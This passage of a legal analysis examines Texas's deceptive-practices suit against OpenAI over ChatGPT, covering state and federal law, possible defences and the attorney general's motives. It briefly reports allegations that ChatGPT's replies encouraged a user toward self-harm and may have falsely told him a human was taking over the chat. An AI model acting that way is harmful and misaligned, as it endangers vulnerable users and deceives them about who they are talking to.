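A dispute over which court should hear the case delayed Florida's suit. OpenAI moved it to federal court in July, and a federal judge sent it back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). If OpenAI tries the same with the Texas suit, which also relies on state law, Paxton will no doubt cite that ruling.

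The free speech objection is stronger against Texas's proposed injunction than against the penalties it seeks. The First Amendment doesn't protect false or misleading advertising, so it poses little obstacle to a penalty for an untrue promise of safety. An order that bars ChatGPT from writing certain things, or that requires an evaluator to approve a model before its public release, looks more like censorship in advance, which courts rarely permit. But if OpenAI won this point by treating ChatGPT's output as its own speech, it would weaken its defense under Section 230, which doesn't protect a company's own speech. A federal appeals court in Philadelphia reasoned similarly about TikTok's video recommendations in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024).

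### What remains of the Texas suit

The wording of the DTPA supports the attorney general's view that he can sue without showing that a Texan was injured. The section on the state's suits doesn't mention the reliance and harm that private consumers must prove. It lets the attorney general sue if he has reason to believe that a business has used a deceptive practice and that a suit would be in the public interest. Texas wrote in its 2025 petition against Roblox that it "is not required to allege injuries" to seek civil penalties, according to Bracewell and Syed. The petition also relied on statements as old as a 2009 blog post.

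OpenAI also cannot easily argue that users should have known better. In *Spradling v. Williams* (1978), the Texas Supreme Court accepted a definition of deception that covers anything capable of deceiving "an ignorant, unthinking, or credulous person". Sam Nelson was credulous to believe that ChatGPT "had to be right", but under that test his credulity would not excuse an advertisement that encouraged it. OpenAI can still ask the court to read its promises together with its warnings and decide whether they were misleading as a whole.

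If a court found that users alone had caused every injury, the parts of the suit would fare differently.

| Part of the Texas suit | Effect of finding that only users caused the injuries |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI advertised ChatGPT falsely as safe and reliable | Survives, because a user's act can't make an advertisement true |
| OpenAI broke the SCOPE Act's rules on parents and children's data | Survives, if the Act covers ChatGPT at all |
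| OpenAI's misrepresentations led to shootings and suicides | Fails, but neither count depends on it |
| Civil penalties | Survive, but may be smaller, because the DTPA makes the gravity of a violation relevant to the amount |
| Compensation for injured Texans, if the state seeks it | Fails |
| An order to stop tips on suicide and violence | Becomes harder to justify, because Texas would have to connect the tips to a continuing deception |

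OpenAI's better defences to the deception count may have little to do with its users. Bracewell and Syed, whose law firm represented Google against Texas, describe several that other companies have tried. In January 2025 a Texas appeals court agreed with Google that misleading statements its employees had allegedly directed from outside the state did not give Texas courts jurisdiction over the company. The television maker LG raised a similar argument, and the state dropped its case against the company before the judge ruled. TikTok argues that people who use a free app are not "consumers" under the DTPA, which would also matter for the free version of ChatGPT. In January 2026 an appeals court turned down TikTok's request to intervene, and the Texas Supreme Court had not considered the argument when Bracewell and Syed wrote. Most companies settle such cases before anyone litigates the penalties,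 so OpenAI may never get a ruling on these defences.

### The Texas AI law that Paxton did not use

Texas also has a law that names these harms. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, prohibits developing or deploying an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims to incite or encourage" people to harm themselves, harm others or commit crimes. Only the attorney general can enforce it. The penalty for a violation that the company can't correct starts at $80,000, eight times the DTPA figure that Smalley reports.

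Paxton based neither of his counts on this Act, probably because it requires proof of intent. ChatGPT's reply to Shamblin may have encouraged him, but Texas would have to prove that OpenAI built or released the system with that aim. OpenAI's training and filters were meant to do the opposite, however badly they worked. Evidence that the company knew of the danger and released the product anyway would suggest recklessness rather than intent.

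Other provisions of the Act would also have caused problems for Texas. The Legislature wrote a version of the user-responsibility objection into the Act, which protects a company when another person uses its system in a prohibited way. The Act also gives a company 60 days to correct a violation before the attorney general can sue. Of the attacks and deaths that Texas reportedly cites, only the Tumbler Ridge shooting happened after the Act took effect.

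OpenAI can use the Act to contest the DTPA claims. Legislators considered AI systems that encourage suicide and crime and chose to penalise only intentional cases. That limit would have much less effect if Paxton could obtain penalties for unintentional cases by calling them deception. Texas can answer that the DTPA punishes false statements to the public, whatever the developer meant the chatbot to do. This answer is strong for the claims about advertising but weak if the state seeks penalties for a harmful reply without identifying a promise that the reply contradicted.

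The AI LEAD Act, a US Senate bill that Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let state attorneys general sue a developer for careless design without showing intent, Rinkerman explains. They would have to prove proximate cause, so arguments about users' choices would matter more than they do under the DTPA. The bill also covers systems that are unreasonably dangerous when people misuse them in foreseeable ways, which would make it hard for a company to rely on its terms of use.

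### OpenAI's reply and Paxton's motives

OpenAI didn't blame its users when Texas sued. Its spokesperson told Smalley that governments have "an important role to play" in setting safety standards, and called for policies that cover the whole industry. The ban on deceptive practices already applies to every company, so this call is a stronger objection to the injunction, which would make OpenAI wait for an evaluator's approval before releasing new models while its competitors could release theirs freely. In a June article, Rinkerman (2026) mentions a related concern, that liability imposed state by state could hold back American AI companies in an international race.

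One of those competitors is Elon Musk, whose company xAI developed the chatbot Grok. Klibanoff reports that Musk was helping to fund Paxton's Senate campaign, and that Texas had taken no action against him although Grok had drawn criticism for letting users make pornographic deepfakes, including of children. California's attorney general was already investigating. Paxton filed the OpenAI suit eleven days before the election. *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (Burnson, 2026) reports that Altman has called Musk's own lawsuit against OpenAI an attempt to use the legal system to slow down a competitor. Altman was not talking about Paxton, but people might understandably suspect the same of the Texas suit.

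There are also reasons to doubt that Musk prompted the suit. Paxton often sues technology companies. Crowell & Moring's *Texas Targets Big Tech With Wave of Suits and Investigations* (2026) describes actions against Netflix, Meta and WhatsApp within days of each other in May. Florida and eight other states had already accused OpenAI of deceiving consumers. Nobody appears to have published evidence that Musk asked for the suit, and even without a donor's prompting, a candidate in a close race could want to be seen fighting a large AI company.

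Even if Paxton sued to please Musk, his allegations could still be true. The transcripts show whether ChatGPT told Shamblin that a human was taking over the chat, and tests can show whether the teenage version works as OpenAI promised. But Paxton's choice of defendant is a good reason to check which facts his lawyers selected and to ask why Texas hasn't applied the same standard to Grok.

A prosecutor's or regulator's motive can occasionally decide a case. In May 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld an order that stopped Paxton from pursuing a demand for documents from Media Matters, a watchdog group that had reported on extremist content on Musk's social network, X. The judges concluded that he had probably retaliated against the group for its reporting. To win on the same ground, OpenAI would have to show that Paxton was punishing it for protected speech. Proof that he was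 helping one of its competitors would not be enough by itself.
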